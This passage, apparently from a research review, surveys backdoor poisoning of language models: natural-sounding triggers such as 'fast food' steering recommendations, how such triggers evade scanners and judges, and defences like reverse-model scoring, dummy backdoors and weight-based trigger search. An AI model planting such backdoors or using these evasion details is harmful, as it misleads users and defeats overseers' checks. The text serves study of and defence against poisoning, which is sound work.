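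Much recent work on attacks has moved from rare words to triggers that fit naturally into a request, such as a topic, a company name or a phrase that resembles an ordinary instruction. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language-model agent to write such triggers and the poisoned examples, in order to test defences. In one test, the phrase "fast food" made models recommend McDonald's.

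The meaningful trigger was no more effective than a rare one. With 200 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, it succeeded 94% to 96% of the time on three models, compared with about 94% to 95% for a rare token at a random position. When the target was a false claim about a company, the meaningful trigger did worse on one model, succeeding 63% of the time compared with 82% for the rare token.

AutoBackdoor was better at avoiding detection. A GPT-4 judge flagged nearly 100% of the prompts with rare tokens but as few as 5% to 8% of those from AutoBackdoor. The comparison favours AutoBackdoor somewhat, because its agent had already revised or discarded examples that seemed unnatural. Still, the gap is much larger than the one between repeated "cf" and Mars sentences on bills.

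Li and colleagues also claim that their backdoors are harder to remove, but their figures only partly support this. After further training on clean data, the McDonald's backdoor and its rare-token version both still worked 73% of the time. In the false-claim test, three of the four removal methods worked better on the meaningful trigger than on a rare token at a random position. Only CROW, which trains a model to keep its internal activations consistent from layer to layer, left the meaningful trigger much stronger than the rare token in both tests.

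Li and colleagues got their weakest results on long inputs. They trained a model to write peer reviews of research papers and to answer "strong accept" when a trigger was present. Even with half of the training data poisoned, a sentence-length trigger worked only 56% of the time. They suggest that the length of the papers weakened the trigger, and Jiang suggests the same about "cf". But a subsection-length trigger worked only 51% of the time, so adding trigger text didn't help here.

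A meaningful trigger also gives the attacker less control over when the backdoor activates. Anyone who asks about fast food may set it off. That suits an attacker who wants to promote a brand, but users would quickly notice a backdoor that made the model respond with a passage about tumours.

Variable triggers can also defeat scanners that look for a repeated string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack, which tries to make a model reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised, then searches them for recurring text. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers and may miss variable ones.

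*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to messages expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This result comes from a single backdoor, but it fits the expectation that a model is less likely to reproduce a theme than an exact phrase.

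### Checking the output against the input

A defender can look for attacks on text generation by comparing the output with the input. For example, a summary about tumours clearly doesn't belong to a bill about taxes. A classification label isn't detailed enough for this comparison, because a wrong "positive" label looks the same as a correct one.

Sun and colleagues turned this into a test. They train a second model in the opposite direction, so that it estimates how probable an input x is, given an output y. They then change the input slightly, for instance by deleting one word, and give the result x′ to the suspect model, which returns y′. The suspicion score is

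score = (1/|x|) × |log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)|

where |x| is the length of the input. If the deleted word is the trigger, the malicious output y disappears and a normal output y′ takes its place. The malicious output says little about the input, so p(x | y) is low, while p(x′ | y′) is much higher. The difference reveals the trigger.

A simpler test, which checks only whether the output changes a lot, works for translation but fails in conversation. Sun and colleagues asked their dialogue model for its name in two slightly different spellings, and it answered "David" to one and "John" to the other. The reverse model raises no alarm here because the question is about equally probable given either answer. On clean dialogue, the simpler test raised a false alarm for 21% of inputs and the reverse model for only 2%.

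The table compares the reverse model with ONION. Each cell gives the share of poisoned inputs the defence caught, followed by the share of clean inputs it flagged by mistake. The translation figures are for the smaller dataset.

| Task and attack | Reverse model | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, rare word | 98% / 1% | 95% / 4% |
| Translation, sentence structure | 93% / 4% | 58% / 47% |
| Translation, no visible trigger | 88% / 12% | 52% / 48% |
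| Dialogue, rare word | 97% / 2% | 94% / 3% |

ONION and the reverse model both work well against rare-word triggers. ONION is barely better than chance against the attack with no visible trigger, while the reverse model still detects most poisoned inputs.

The test may not work on long documents. A translation determines nearly every word of the source sentence, but a summary gives little information about most words in a bill. If a correct translation makes each of ten words in an 18-word sentence 100 times more probable than an unrelated output would, the score is about 2.6. If a correct summary does the same for 50 words in a 1,659-word bill, the score is only 0.14. A long input can therefore weaken this defence for much the same reason that it weakens a short trigger.

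Detection also depends on the choice of target. The tumour passage is easy to detect because it has nothing to do with the input. A summary with altered numbers, or a correct summary that begins "The following news is fake:", still contains much of the article's information, so the reverse model might score it as nearly normal.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Several defences from 2026 try to find or remove a backdoor without examples of poisoned inputs. Kim and Lee let the defender plant backdoors too. During training, the defender adds four triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", each paired with a string of unrelated words. The aim is to make the model handle the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers in a similar way. The defender then trains the model to ignore its own triggers, using 128 clean examples and the loss

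L = CE(x, y) − λ · log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) )

CE is the ordinary loss on the correct answer y to the instruction x. x_d is the instruction with a defender's trigger, y_d is the unrelated words, π is the probability the model assigns, and σ maps the ratio to a number below 1. The second term rewards the model for assigning more probability to the correct answer when the trigger is present.

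On Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, this cut every attack's success rate to below 4%, including attacks using "cf" and those using the inserted sentence. The result depended heavily on the number of defensive triggers. On a smaller Qwen model with insults as the target, attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time with four defensive triggers, but between 39% and 97% of the time with six. Kim and Lee suspect that with too many triggers, the model learns to respond specially to anything odd. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger would have no direct way to notice this.

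Iwahana and colleagues found that different triggers cause similar changes in a model's later layers. They therefore plant a dummy backdoor with the same purpose as the attacker's but a known trigger, and train the model to refuse harmful requests when that trigger is present. Their method can also be applied to a finished model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the success rate of a random-string backdoor from 84% to 1% and that of a backdoor triggered by Shakespearean style from 93% to 7%. Ordinary refusal training, without the dummy trigger, reduced them only to 58% and 88%.

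The defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to produce, though. A dummy backdoor that produced insults didn't reliably remove one that produced harmful answers. The method also worked when the attacker's target was the fixed phrase "You are stupid", but a defender who knew the phrase could search the outputs for it instead. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence against backdoors designed to evade it.

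Khilar tries to identify the trigger from the model's weights, without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect to get the change ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, it then computes

salience of k = ‖ΔW · x[k]‖

where x[k] is the vector that represents the token at the layer in question. A high value means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token. Because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, the method compares each value with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

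Two features of the method make it unsuitable for the attacks in Jiang's experiments. It ignores candidates with fewer than three letters, so it could never return "cf". Under prefix-tuning, ΔW would be zero, so there would be nothing to measure. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the statistic can train the model to suppress it without weakening the backdoor.

| Study | What the defender needs | Best evidence | Main weakness |
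|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | control of training, 128 clean examples | all attacks below 4% on two larger models | fails with too many defensive triggers |
| Iwahana and colleagues | knowledge of the attacker's aim | 84% to 1% for a random string | weak if the aim is different |
| Khilar | trusted original model, several clean fine-tuned ones | trigger token found in 14 of 14 backdoors | attacker can suppress the signal |

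Finding a trigger doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that switches the output language and found that some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but disabling them rarely stopped the behaviour.

### Why testing with "cf" alone can mislead

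If a company plants a "cf" backdoor in a test copy of its summarisation system and the backdoor fails, that does not show that its training method is safe from poisoning. On bills with prefix-tuning, the Mars sentences worked where "cf" failed.

The problem isn't limited to small models or long inputs. In Kim and Lee's experiments on Qwen3-8B with short instructions, the trigger "cf" succeeded 42% to 49% of the time and the inserted sentence 82% to 86%. They argue that a model can recognise a sentence as a trigger more easily. The gap between the two triggers was much smaller on Llama2-7B, so a test with "cf" could also make Qwen3-8B look far more secure than Llama2-7B when both are highly vulnerable to a sentence trigger.

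Evaluating a defence only against "cf" is just as risky. ONION looks effective against a rare-word trigger in most of the experiments above, but nearly useless against a sentence trigger. A perplexity filter tested only on bills with repeated "cf" would seem to catch most poisoned examples, but it catches almost none in emails.

Someone who receives a finished model might instead type "cf" into it to check for a backdoor. This can occasionally work even if the attacker chose another trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words can also activate a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues gave the word "BadMagic" to Llama-3.1-8B models that had never been trained on it. In a model with a random-string backdoor, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5% without a trigger to 33% with the word. In a model whose backdoor responded to sentence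 structure, it rose from 3% to 5%, a difference of two prompts out of 99. An odd word may therefore reveal a backdoor built on another odd word, but it is a poor test for other kinds.

A more informative test of a training method would compare a single rare word, a repeated rare word and a natural sentence as triggers in documents of realistic length. It would also use the same fine-tuning method as the real system and try more than one poison rate, since either can determine whether a trigger works.
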